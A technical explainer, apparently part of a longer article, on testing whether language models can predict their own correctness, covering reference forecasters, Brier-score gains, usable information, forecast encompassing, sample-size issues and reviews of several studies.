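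A question contains information about a model's success in the same sense, with the weights as the key. Suppose a model's weights store a secret number, the seed, and a good pseudorandom generator uses the seed and the question to determine whether the model answers correctly. The model answers 60% of questions correctly. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no efficient program without the seed can tell such a generator's output from true randomness. The best practical outsider would therefore forecast 60% every time and score 0.24, while the model could read its seed and score 0. An outsider with unlimited computing power would also score 0, so the model has an advantage only over limited outsiders.

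Real models are less extreme, and outsiders can find patterns in their successes. Finzi and colleagues give a similar example from Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer that can't calculate every step can still learn that certain shapes, such as "gliders", persist and move in predictable ways. An assessor does the same kind of thing when it learns that a model fails on obscure sport questions.

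The test therefore always compares a model with a class of forecasters that have stated data and computing power. Anyone who reports that a model "beat the reference" needs to state what data the reference learned from and what kind of program it was.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Let V be the class of forecasters we allow, X the question and O the outcome. Score each forecaster with the logarithmic score, and write H_V(O | X) for the lowest average penalty that any forecaster in V can achieve by reading X, and H_V(O) for the lowest it can achieve without X. The information about O that the class can use in X is

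I_V(X → O) = H_V(O) − H_V(O | X)

The class must let its forecasters ignore what they read, which ensures that this quantity is never negative.

To measure what a self-prediction S offers beyond the question, we can use the version that Hewitt and colleagues developed for comparing activations with a baseline:

I_V(S → O | X) = H_V(O | X) − H_V(O | X, S)

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this conditional quantity as the information in one variable that is usable beyond another. Here, it is how much the best forecaster in the class improves when it sees the self-prediction as well as the question. With the squared penalty instead of the logarithmic one, this would be the improvement in Brier score.

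Suppose V contains only forecasters that can recognize a question's topic and read B's forecast. The lowest penalty they can get without using either is 0.673. Using the topic lowers it to 0.587, so the usable information in the question is 0.086. If B ignores the topic, using its forecasts as well lowers the penalty to 0.462, so they add 0.125 of usable information. They would add none if they depended only on the topic.

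If the class also includes forecasters that recognize well-known subjects, the lowest penalty from the question alone falls from 0.587 to 0.499. Xu and colleagues proved that enlarging a class can never raise the lowest penalty, with or without the self-prediction. But it can lower both penalties by different amounts, so the difference between them can grow or shrink. The result is certain only when V contains every possible forecaster. The definition then becomes Shannon's classical one, and a self-prediction made before the answer adds nothing, because the model computed it from the question and, at most, some unrelated randomness.

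The definition assumes we have found the best forecaster in the class, but a real forecaster has to learn from a limited record. Xu and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error. For typical classes, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and it is larger for richer classes. A powerful language model trained on 200 of the target's results could therefore lose to a simple table of topics. If the target beat that language model, this would be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the same model trained on 10,000 results might have beaten the target.

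### When the reference wins by being cleverer

A reference can also be too strong for a fair test. Suppose the target is a small model that detects gaps in its memory fairly well, and the reference is one of the best models available, trained on the target's record. The reference may be able to estimate how obscure the 1948 Olympics are, which wrong answers are tempting and how small models usually go wrong. If it forecasts better than the target, that may be because it is better at analyzing the questions. Privileged access means having an advantage over observers with *comparable* resources, so the target could have it and still forecast worse than a far more capable reference.

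Someone who only wants good forecasts should compare the target with the strongest reference, and consult that reference if it predicts the target's failures better. But a researcher who wants to know whether the target has access to information about itself must separate that access from general ability.

The simplest remedy is to use a reference model about the same size as the target, though models of equal size can still differ in ability. Ashuach and colleagues compared three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and an embedding model with about 8 billion. They trained the same kind of probe on each model's representation of the question, always to predict the target's success.

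A crossed design corrects for such differences by having each model predict every model, including itself. In this invented example, a strong model and a weak model each predict itself and the other, and the entries are AUROCs.

| Predictor | Predicting the strong model | Predicting the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Weak model | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The strong model is better at predicting the weak one than the weak one is itself, 0.78 against 0.75. Seen alone, that comparison would suggest that the weak model has no special access to itself. But the strong model is the better predictor in both columns, and its lead shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03 when the weak model predicts itself. Suppose each AUROC is the sum of the predictor's general ability, the ease of predicting the target and a bonus for predicting oneself. Ability and ease then cancel out of

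½ × (0.80 + 0.75 − 0.78 − 0.71) = 0.03

which is the average bonus. The calculation assumes that the effects add up, which can't be exactly true of a score that stops at 1. The bonus may also have a public cause. A model that saw little text about handball in training may both fail at handball questions and find them odd, and an outsider with the same training text would notice the same thing.

Ashuach and colleagues also point out that models tend to succeed on the same questions. A second model may detect that it knows an answer, and that signal will usually be right about the target too. The two models could then predict the target's success equally well even if each had access to its own knowledge. To prevent this, Ashuach and colleagues also scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe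 trained only on the disputed ones could learn to reverse the second model's signal.

With this remedy, the gap between the probes can exaggerate what the target's probe contributes. On the disputed questions, any signal of the second model's own success predicts the target's failure, so the second model's probe can do worse than guessing. It therefore helps to check that the target's probe also beats 0.5 by itself.

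*Strangers to Themselves* controls for ability in another way, by keeping the predictor the same and changing whom the question is about. A model reads a set of test items and predicts how often it would, for example, give up a correct answer under pressure. In a separate request, it reads the same items and predicts how often "capable AI agents in general" would do so. The same model makes both predictions, so a better forecast about itself can't be due to greater general ability.

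A tie is harder to interpret. A model asked about AI agents in general might consult its own tendencies and assume that others share them, as people often do. Both of its answers would then draw on its access to itself, so comparing them would not reveal that access. The study therefore also scores each model's predictions about itself against every other model's behaviour. If a model has consulted its own tendencies, and they differ from those of other models, its predictions should fit its own behaviour best.

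## Beating the reference and adding to it

A comparison with a reference forecaster can support two claims. The self-prediction *beats* the reference if it scores better, and it *adds* to the reference if a forecaster with both does better than one with the reference alone. A self-prediction can score worse than the reference and still add to it, and it can beat a badly calibrated reference without adding anything.

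### A signal that loses but adds

Suppose the model either signals "I know" or gives no signal on each of our 1,000 questions. The table shows how many of its answers are right.

| | "I know" | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 270 of 300 (90%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Sport | 125 of 250 (50%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Both topics | 395 of 550 (71.8%) | 205 of 450 (45.6%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

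Someone who sees only the signal can do no better than forecast 71.8% after "I know" and 45.6% otherwise. The Brier score of those forecasts is

0.55 × 0.718 × 0.282 + 0.45 × 0.456 × 0.544 ≈ 0.223

The topic reader scores 0.200, so the signal's skill score against it is about −0.11. By that test, the signal predicts the model's success less accurately than a forecast based only on whether the question is about geography or sport.

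Someone who has both the topic and the signal can forecast 90%, 65%, 50% or 30%, and scores

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.1875

The score of 0.1875 is 0.0125 better than the topic reader's 0.200. The *added skill* is 1 − 0.1875/0.200, or 6.25%. The 0.0125 gain equals the average squared change in the topic reader's forecasts. The lack of a signal lowers the forecast for 200 geography questions by 15 points, and the signal or its absence moves the other 800 forecasts by 10 points, so the average is 0.2 × 0.15² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.0125.

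In *Calibrating sufficiently*, Tasche (2021) discusses *grouping loss*, the gap between the information someone could observe and the information a calibrated forecast uses. Relative to someone who sees both the topic and the signal, the topic reader's grouping loss is 0.0125 and the signal's is about 0.035.

A self-prediction can also beat the reference without adding to it, but only if the reference is poorly calibrated. Suppose an overconfident topic reader forecasts 100% for geography and 20% for sport, and has a Brier score of 0.24. A self-prediction that gives 80% for geography and 40% for sport scores 0.20, for a skill score of 0.167. But anyone with the topic reader's record could correct its forecasts to the same 80% and 40%, and the self-prediction would then add nothing.

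If the reference is already as well calibrated as it can be, a self-prediction that beats it must also add to it, because a forecaster with both could use the self-prediction alone.

### Sufficiency

In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) use the concept of sufficiency to separate beating the reference from adding to it. One forecaster is sufficient for another if we can reproduce the second's record from the first's forecasts alone. The reproduction may use chance, but each forecast must appear as often before successes, and as often before failures, as it does in the original record.

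The topic reader is sufficient for the signal, because it can imitate the signal by saying "I know" on a random 87.5% of the geography questions and a random 22.5% of the sport questions. On average, it would say "I know" 550 times, and 0.875 × 400 + 0.225 × 200 = 395 of those answers would be right, the same as for the real signal. This fake signal has the same Brier score, resolution and AUROC as the real one, but it adds no information beyond the topic, because it is random within each topic.

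To tell the two signals apart, as with B's two possible records, one has to look at the topic and the signal together and ask whether

P(o = 1 | topic, signal) = P(o = 1 | topic)

If this holds for every topic and signal, the topic reader is sufficient for the *pair*, and the signal adds nothing. It holds for the fake signal but not for the real one, since "I know" raises the success rate from 65% to 90% in geography and from 30% to 50% in sport. DeGroot and Fienberg report that a forecaster who is sufficient for the pair is always sufficient for the other forecaster alone, but the converse does not always hold.

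The same distinction applies when weather forecasters have several forecasts of the same rain. *Screening probability forecasts* (Clemen, Murphy and Winkler, 1995) proposes sufficiency as the test for choosing one forecast and "extraneousness" as the test for combining several. The second test removes forecasts that add no information to the combination.

Sufficiency doesn't rank every pair of forecasters. Suppose a model flags 100 questions, gets all of them wrong, and gets 600 of the other 900 right. The calibrated forecasts are 0% for the flagged questions and 66.7% for the rest. Their Brier score is 0.9 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.200, the same as the topic reader's. Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the flagging model scores better than the topic reader, 0.573 to 0.587.

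The better forecaster for a user depends on the cost of a missed mistake. If checking an answer costs $1 and a missed mistake costs $4, a user of the topic reader checks only the sport answers and pays $900, while a user of the flags has to check everything and pays $1,000. If a missed mistake costs only $1.50, the user of the topic reader checks nothing and pays $600, while the user of the flags checks the flagged answers and pays $550. Neither forecaster is sufficient for the other, so we can't say which one beats the other without choosing a score or a set of costs.

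### Forecast encompassing

Economists test for an addition with a regression. One forecast *encompasses* another if combining them is no more accurate than using the first alone. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, apply the idea to probabilities, such as the chance of a recession. With r for the reference, s for the self-prediction and o for the outcome, the most general of their three regressions is

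o = α + β₁r + β₂s + error

The reference encompasses the self-prediction if β₂ = 0.

In our example, r is 80% or 40% and s is 71.8% or 45.6%. The best-fitting weights are 0.94 for the topic reader and 0.85 for the signal, with α = −0.48. The regression's forecasts for the four groups are 89%, 67%, 51% and 29%, which are close to the true rates. Its Brier score is 0.1877, so it achieves almost all of the gain.

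The weights add up to about 1.8 because each forecast, though calibrated, leaves out information that the other has. When a geography question also gets the signal, the forecasts of 80% and 72% both give reasons for optimism, and the right forecast is higher than either.

A weighted average of two forecasts can't be higher than both. In Clements and Harvey's second regression, the weights must add up to one, as in an average. In our example, the topic reader gets a weight of 72% and the signal 28%. The Brier score is then 0.196, so averaging achieves only about a third of the available gain. DeGroot and Fienberg give a more extreme example: averaging a forecaster who is always right with one who always states the base rate produces badly calibrated forecasts. With our base rate of 60%, the average would be 80% before every success and 30% before every failure.

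Averaging can also make a forecaster appear to add information when it adds none. Averaging the overconfident topic reader's forecasts of 100% and 20% with forecaster A's constant 60% gives 80% and 40%, which improves the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20 even though A's forecast never changes. The general regression can give the overconfident reader a weight of one half without using A, so including A makes no difference.

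Clements and Harvey's third regression fixes the reference's weight at one, which causes a similar problem. They show that the second and third versions can indicate that a forecast adds information to the reference when the general regression does not, and this happened in their simulations when forecasts used information inefficiently. Self-predictions and untrained references are likely to be inefficient in this way, so the general regression is the safer choice.

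Even that regression assumes that the signal has the same effect in every topic. Suppose the model says "I know" on half of the questions in each topic, and that its success rate with the signal is 90% rather than 70% in geography, but 30% rather than 50% in sport. The regression gives the signal a weight of zero, while a forecaster with a separate rate for each combination of topic and signal improves its Brier score by 0.01. Clements and Harvey (2011), in *Combining probability forecasts*, confirm that the conclusion can depend on how one combines the forecasts.

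Whether a forecast adds anything also depends on the reference. In Clements and Harvey's simulations, a rival forecast that used no direct cause of the outcome still improved on the reference if it was correlated with a cause that the reference had left out. The model's signal could be adding to our reference in the same way, through its correlation with how well known a subject is. It would have the record in our table if it came up on about 244 of the 250 geography questions about well-known subjects and 56 of the 250 about obscure ones, and on about 188 and 62 in sport, with no other connection to success. The signal would then be a rough guide to fame, and it would add nothing to a reference that used both topic and fame.

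### Which claim "knows what it knows" needs

There is a reasonable case for requiring the model to beat the topic reader. The model also reads the question, so it has all the information about the topic that the topic reader has. A forecaster that knows itself should allow for its weakness in sport, but this model says "I know" for half of the sport questions and gets half of those wrong. A person who did the same wouldn't get much credit for self-knowledge, and a friend who knew only that person's weak subjects would give better advice about when to trust them.

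The argument for requiring a model only to add to the topic reader's forecast, not beat it, is that the topic reader's advantage comes from a record of the model's graded answers, which the model may never have had. A teacher with five years of marks may forecast a student's exam results better than the student can. But the student may know which of two poems she revised last night, and the teacher doesn't. If the student can use that to tell which exam question she will answer well, she knows something about herself that the marks don't show, even if the teacher's overall forecast is better.

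The second answer fits the argument for a strong reference better. Under that argument, only what a reader of the question can't supply counts as evidence, and the addition measures this. Requiring a win also makes the verdict depend on irrelevant improvements in the reference. If the reader learned something about the questions unrelated to the signal, the model could go from winning to losing without any change in what it detects about itself.

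Beating the reference matters for a different claim, that users can rely on the model's own confidence instead of an outside forecaster. The one with the better score is the better choice for users who can consult only one, but if they can consult both, what matters is how much the model's confidence adds to the outside forecast.

However, adding to the reference is an easy test to pass, because with enough questions even a gain of 0.0001 would be statistically significant. A gain that small would not show that a model knows what it knows, so the size of the gain matters as much as its existence. In our example, the signal removes about 6% of the topic reader's error. If the topic reader is a strong enough reference, this is evidence that the model knows a little about what it knows.

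### Fitting and scoring on different questions

The examples so far assume that we know the true success rates. A researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of questions, and the estimates will look more accurate than they are if the researcher fits and scores them on the same questions.

If the topic reader uses 50 narrow topics with 20 questions each, and the model's signal is a coin toss, combining the two means estimating 100 success rates instead of 50. If outcomes within a topic have an average variance of 0.2, the 50 extra rates improve the score on the same 1,000 questions by about 50 × 0.2/1,000 = 0.01, purely by fitting chance patterns. This is almost as large as the real gain of 0.0125. On new questions, the combination would do about 0.01 worse than the topic reader. With a regression that uses a single weight for the signal, this error is much smaller, about 0.0002.

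The safest procedure uses three sets of questions. The researcher trains the reference on the first set. The reference then forecasts the second set, which it hasn't seen, and the researcher uses that set to fit both a recalibration of the reference alone and a combination of the reference with the self-prediction. The researcher uses the third set only for scoring.

The second set has to be new to the reference because a powerful forecaster partly memorizes the outcomes it trained on. Its forecasts for those questions make it look more accurate than it is, so a combination fitted to them would give too much weight to the reference and too little to the self-prediction. Recalibrating the reference on its own also matters, because otherwise the combination could score better than the reference just by correcting its overconfidence.

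The self-prediction needs the same treatment if the researcher also wants to know whether it beats the reference. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* gives a procedure that corrects any forecaster's calibration as outcomes arrive, without losing its ability to sort the cases. A user who sees only the model's original numbers also needs the uncorrected score.

If there are too few questions for three sets, the researcher can divide them into, say, five parts, fit on four and score on the fifth, and rotate until every part has been scored. Questions from the same source should stay in the same part. *Strangers to Themselves* follows a strict version of this procedure. The researchers chose their prompts and settings on one set of conditions, keeping related conditions together when they rotated the parts. After specifying their claims, they scored the final choices once on a separate set.

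### Comparing scores question by question

A better forecast often gets a worse score on a single question, so one question shows little about which forecast is better. The table shows how much the signal improves the topic reader's Brier score on one question of each kind.

| Group | Change in forecast | Gain if right | Gain if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, "I know" | 80% to 90% | 0.03 | −0.17 |
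| Geography, no signal | 80% to 65% | −0.0825 | 0.2175 |
| Sport, "I know" | 40% to 50% | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Sport, no signal | 40% to 30% | −0.13 | 0.07 |

Over all 1,000 questions, the average gain is 0.0125, with a standard deviation of 0.099. The standard error, which measures how far the average would typically stray by chance, is therefore 0.099/√1,000, or about 0.003. The average gain is about four times that, so it is unlikely to be luck.

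The researcher should score both forecasters on the same questions and analyze the differences between their scores. Some questions produce a large penalty for any forecaster, and pairing cancels most of that variation. If the topic reader and the combination each had their own 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.008, and the same gain would be only 1.5 standard errors. The researcher would then need about seven times as many questions to match the precision of pairing.

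In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) provide a real example. They gave models questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and tested the differences between scores by bootstrapping the questions. On about 1,500 recent questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183, with a 95% interval from 0.173 to 0.193. The later Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, with an interval from 0.181 to 0.203. These intervals overlap heavily, but the interval for the paired difference of 0.009 excluded zero, so the newer model was measurably worse on these questions.

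The number of questions needed depends mainly on the size of the gain. Where the signal changes a forecast from r to the true success rate c, the expected gain is (c − r)², and the standard deviation of the gain is 2|c − r|√(c(1 − c)). It follows that a gain of k standard errors needs roughly

N ≈ 4k² × (the combination's Brier score)/(gain)

For two standard errors, this gives 16 × 0.1875/0.0125 = 240. An exact calculation for our example gives about 250. A gain of 0.001 would need about 3,000.

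Those figures are a minimum. With 250 questions, the *expected* gain is two standard errors, so the measured gain would fall short of that about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching two standard errors requires about 500 questions. A non-significant result with only 100 questions is very little evidence against self-knowledge.

Repeated answers don't count as extra questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If a model answers 100 questions ten times each, the bootstrap should draw from the 100 questions, keeping each question's ten answers together, and not from the 1,000 separate results. If several questions come from the same article, it should draw them as a group. The bootstrap doesn't capture chance variation from fitting the forecasters, which the researcher can check by repeating the whole procedure with different divisions of the data.

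### Why small samples inflate resolution

Some studies report a self-prediction's resolution instead of a difference between scores. Researchers usually sort the forecasts into bins and measure how much the success rates vary from bin to bin. Some of this variation is chance, so even a useless forecaster seems to have some resolution. If its forecasts fall into K bins at random, the expected value is

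(K − 1) × ō(1 − ō)/N

With ten bins, 200 questions and a base rate of 60%, that is 9 × 0.24/200, or about 0.011. The signal's true resolution is only 0.24 − 0.223 = 0.017, so researchers could easily mistake noise for self-knowledge in a study of that size.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed a correction that subtracts an estimate of this chance variation. In the notation we have used for Murphy's decomposition, it is

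corrected resolution
= resolution − (1/N) Σ nₖōₖ(1 − ōₖ)/(nₖ − 1) + ō(1 − ō)/(N − 1)

The sum leaves out bins with only one forecast. The first correction also applies to the reliability term, and the second to uncertainty, so the three terms still add up to the same score.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) tested the correction on artificial forecasts with a true resolution of about 0.029. Over 100 trials of 250 forecasts each, the ordinary estimate was on average 0.0032 too high, and the corrected one was 0.0003 too low.

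Ferro and Fricker point out that the ordinary method always tends to overestimate reliability errors but can overestimate or underestimate resolution. It underestimates resolution when a forecaster sorts the questions almost perfectly, with success rates near 0% and 100%, because there is then hardly any chance variation within the bins to subtract, and the last term of the formula makes the correction positive. Ferro and Fricker also prove that no decomposition can remove the bias entirely.

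A gain in Brier score measured on new questions avoids this problem because it doesn't require bins. It is therefore the better main result, and the corrected resolution can supplement it by helping to explain the gain.

### Wrong answer keys

If graders mark 5% of the answers wrongly at random, every group's success rate moves towards 50%, and the differences between groups shrink to 90% of their true size. The gain depends on the squares of these differences, so it falls to 81% of its true value, from 0.0125 to about 0.010. Random errors therefore make self-knowledge look weaker than it is. They also raise the lowest achievable score from 0 to about 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, even for a forecaster that knows for certain which answers are right.

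Systematic grading errors can favour either the reference or the self-prediction. The reference can learn from the model's record which kinds of question have flawed answer keys, as in Seo and colleagues' example of Daniel Bernoulli's field. The model can't detect these flaws by examining its own knowledge. But if the grader is another language model with the same misconceptions, it will accept some of the model's confident wrong answers, and the self-prediction will get credit for that confidence.

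The remedy is to have people check a sample of the grades. Xi and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to grade answers from the smaller Qwen3-14B, then checked 700 of the grades by hand. The sample should include answers marked right and answers marked wrong, at both high and low confidence. If researchers checked only high-confidence answers marked wrong, every correction would improve the self-prediction's score.

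### The limit set by chance

When a model answers partly at random, no advance forecast can avoid the expected penalty q(1 − q), where q is the model's chance of success on the question. Researchers can estimate the average penalty by having the model answer each question several times. If it is right c times out of m, the unbiased estimate for that question is

c(m − c)/(m(m − 1))

For seven right answers out of ten, this gives 21/90, or 0.233. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.3 gives 0.21, which is too low because the observed rate fits these ten answers better than the true rate does.

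If the average for our 1,000 questions were 0.12, the topic reader could improve by at most 0.200 − 0.12 = 0.08. The signal's gain of 0.0125 would then be 16% of the possible improvement, compared with an added skill of 6.25%. Both figures are worth reporting. The limit of 0.12 is a best case, because it assumes a forecaster that knows the exact chance of success on every question. For a model that always gives the same answer, the limit is a perfect score of zero, which no realistic forecaster would reach.

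A forecaster's own confidence can't replace this estimate. Bröcker and Bach distinguish the skill a forecast would have if its probabilities were correct from the skill it can achieve after recalibration. If B's forecasts of 90% and 50% were correct, they would get a Brier score of 0.17. After recalibration, B can get no better than 0.20.

Repeated answers also make the comparison more precise. The difference between two Brier scores is linear in the outcome o, so replacing a single outcome with the share of right answers removes most of the noise without changing the expected gain. With ten answers per question and an average penalty of 0.12 from chance, the standard error in our example would fall from 0.003 to about 0.002.

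*Strangers to Themselves* applies the same idea to predictions of how often a model behaves in a certain way. Because the measured rates are noisy, even a perfect prediction would not correlate perfectly with them. The study estimates this ceiling by simulation, drops the cases where the measurements are too noisy or too uniform to rank, and reports the remaining correlations as fractions of the ceiling.

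The study also estimates how much a self-prediction could add. If the average behaviour of other models correlates with the target's behaviour at r, and the ceiling is c, then at most 1 − (r/c)² of the measurable variation is specific to the target. This share was about 4% for success on different subjects and up to 97% for some tests of whether models follow rules while using tools. A self-prediction of success on different subjects may therefore add nothing because there was almost nothing to add.

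### What to report

A report of such a test should state:

- whether the model made its forecast before or after answering, and how the researchers obtained it;
- what the reference forecaster could read, what record it learned from and what kind of program it was;
- the number of questions and the model's success rate, overall and by topic;
- which questions the researchers used for training, for fitting the combination and for scoring;
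- the Brier scores of the reference, the self-prediction and their combination on the same questions, with and without recalibration;
- how the researchers combined the forecasts;
- the average gain per question, its standard error, and whether they resampled answers, questions or groups of questions;
- who or what graded the answers, and how many errors a check by hand found;
- the best score that chance variation in the model's answers would allow.

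## What the comparisons show about predicting correctness

Researchers have compared models' predictions of their own correctness with references that range from a coin toss to another language model trained on the target model's record. Models easily beat the weak references, but most of their advantage disappears against the strong ones, and what remains is small enough that the details of each experiment can affect the result.

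### Coin tosses and word counts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They compared the resulting AUROCs with 0.5, the weakest possible reference. Most models beat 0.5, and all overestimated their success rate. Anyone who can tell a simple script from a complicated one would also beat 0.5, so beating it is little evidence of self-knowledge.

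In another experiment, each model received nine contract offers in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a task and cost it $1 if it failed, and the model could solve about half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became no better at telling which tasks it could solve, but its profits rose because it learned to decline more contracts, which an outsider with a record of its failures could also have advised it to do.

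*LLMs Encode Their Failures* used somewhat better references. It recorded models' activations at the end of each problem, before the models had written anything, and trained probes on them to predict success. It also trained two simple predictors on the same problems, one using only the question's length and the other using TF-IDF word weights. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

| Target and task | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
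|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, brief reasoning | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, long reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

(Success means a correct single answer for the first two rows, a correct majority among five answers for GPT-OSS, and at least one working program out of five for the last two rows.)

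The probe usually predicts correctness best, but question length did better for one model and TF-IDF for another. On programming, the probe's AUROC of 0.91 is only slightly higher than the 0.86 from counting words.

Another reference in the study is a difficulty score for about 4,000 competition problems, based on how well school students did on them. The probe predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than this score did, however long the model reasoned. The researchers concluded that models represent a kind of difficulty that is specific to them. That may be right, but only the probe had learned from GPT-OSS's past results. A predictor without access to GPT-OSS's activations could also have learned from those results which problems are harder for this model than for students. A fairer reference would be a probe trained to predict GPT-OSS's results from another model's activations, but the study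 doesn't include one.

Longer reasoning raised GPT-OSS's success rate from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. One explanation is that success then depends more on steps the model hasn't yet taken. However, a small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76, so the simple probe missed much of the information in them.

### Delegating to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied models' choices instead of asking for their confidence. Each model first answered every question in an ordinary test. Later, in the "Delegate Game", it chose whether to answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past results it had seen. The aim was to get as many questions right as possible as a team. A model that can detect what it knows should keep the questions it got right in the test and delegate the others.

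The model could also do this by delegating whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore measured the *partial correlation* between the model's test result and its choice, which is the correlation left after a regression removes what other variables can explain. Those variables included the question's topic, answer type and length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

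This tests whether a model's choices add information to a reference, and many of the 17 models passed on at least one of the four question sets. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, so the best model's choices could remove about 9% (0.3²) of the error left by a regression on the other variables. In our running example, the "I know" signal removed 6.25% of the topic reader's error, equivalent to a partial correlation of 0.25. Most of Ackerman's results were weaker than that, and few models showed the effect on all four sets.

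The reference is also fairly weak. It uses the topic and some surface features, but doesn't process the question as a fine-tuned language model would. Ackerman accepts that it is hard to be certain the controls removed every outward sign of difficulty. The most demanding control is the model's estimate of what other people know, because it can reflect how obscure the subject is. That control could also remove too much, if the model bases its estimate on its own memory.

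Ackerman found higher figures with a second measure, the entropy of each model's probabilities over the answer options, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. The partial correlation between entropy in the test and the choice to delegate reached nearly 0.5, so the choices followed the model's uncertainty more closely than its mistakes. The uncertainty was itself a poor guide to correctness, which fits this result. The probability of the chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75.

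The models also misread features of the questions when deciding what to delegate. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another. Some of the others hardly delegated, even to a teammate who had got everything right. A model's choices can therefore add information to a reference forecast even if the model doesn't use that information well.

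### The pooled confidence of 20 models

Moran and Whiting used a reference that draws on much more knowledge, the average confidence of all the models in their study. They asked each of 20 models whether it could solve problems from six benchmarks, yes or no. For a typical model on each benchmark, they then repeated the question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its self-prediction. The table gives AUROCs for predicting that model's success.

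| Questions | Target | Own confidence | Pooled confidence | Surface features | Surface features and reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (LegalBench) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics (MathBench) | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| Scientific code (SciCode) | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
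| Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The pooled confidence did better in six of the seven rows and practically tied in the other. For predicting whether Claude 3 Haiku will answer a question, it was much better to ask all 20 models about themselves than to ask Haiku 20 times.

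Self-prediction did worse than the pool, but the pool has advantages unrelated to access. Averaging many models cancels their individual errors, and some of them are far more capable than Haiku. Moran and Whiting didn't combine a model's confidence with the pool's, so we can't tell from the table whether the model's confidence would have added anything.

The last two columns show forecasts from a simple classifier. One version used only features of the question, such as length and readability. The model's own confidence clearly beat it in four rows, roughly tied with it in two and lost badly on contracts, where the model did worse than guessing. The other version also used features of the reasoning the model wrote before it said yes or no, such as how often it used words like "maybe". That version beat the model's own confidence in four rows. Longer reasoning tended to precede failure. The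 reasoning therefore contained information about the model's chances of success that its yes or no left out.

Most of the study is about a different question, whether differences in the models' confidence match differences in their abilities. Ordinary correlations are misleading here. Suppose one model says yes to 300 of 1,000 questions, and another says yes to the same 300 plus 300 more. Their replies have a correlation of only 0.53, although both models could be using the same scale of difficulty with different cut-offs. Moran and Whiting instead used *tetrachoric* correlations, which estimate how closely the underlying scales agree. A single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence on general knowledge and 48% on exam questions. It accounted for only 25% on MathBench, but Moran and Whiting treat the analysis of all the reasoning benchmarks, including MathBench,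 as exploratory because its assumptions may not hold for them.

The researchers then compared the models two at a time. If the models' confidence reflects their own abilities, a model that predicts it can solve a problem should do better on it than one that predicts it can't. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for Omni-MATH. Even this small relationship disappeared for pairs with similar overall accuracy. When one model is both more accurate and more confident overall, the pair will show a positive relationship even if neither model can predict which particular questions it will get right.

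This comparison comes closer to testing whether a model's confidence adds information, because any difficulty that both models recognize cancels out. To check that the comparison could detect such an effect, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions at random while keeping each model's confidence paired with its own results. This simulates models that predict their own correctness as well as the real ones do but find different questions hard. The relationship was then much stronger than in the real data on every benchmark except MathBench. This suggests that the models can tell easier questions from harder ones to some extent, but that nearly all of them find the same questions hard.

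Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar consensus in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, when they had more than 20 models rate how difficult exam questions would be for students. The models' ratings agreed better with each other than with the students' results. Each model's ratings were also hardly better than chance at separating the questions it got right from those it got wrong. This is only indirect evidence about self-prediction, because the models were rating difficulty for students.

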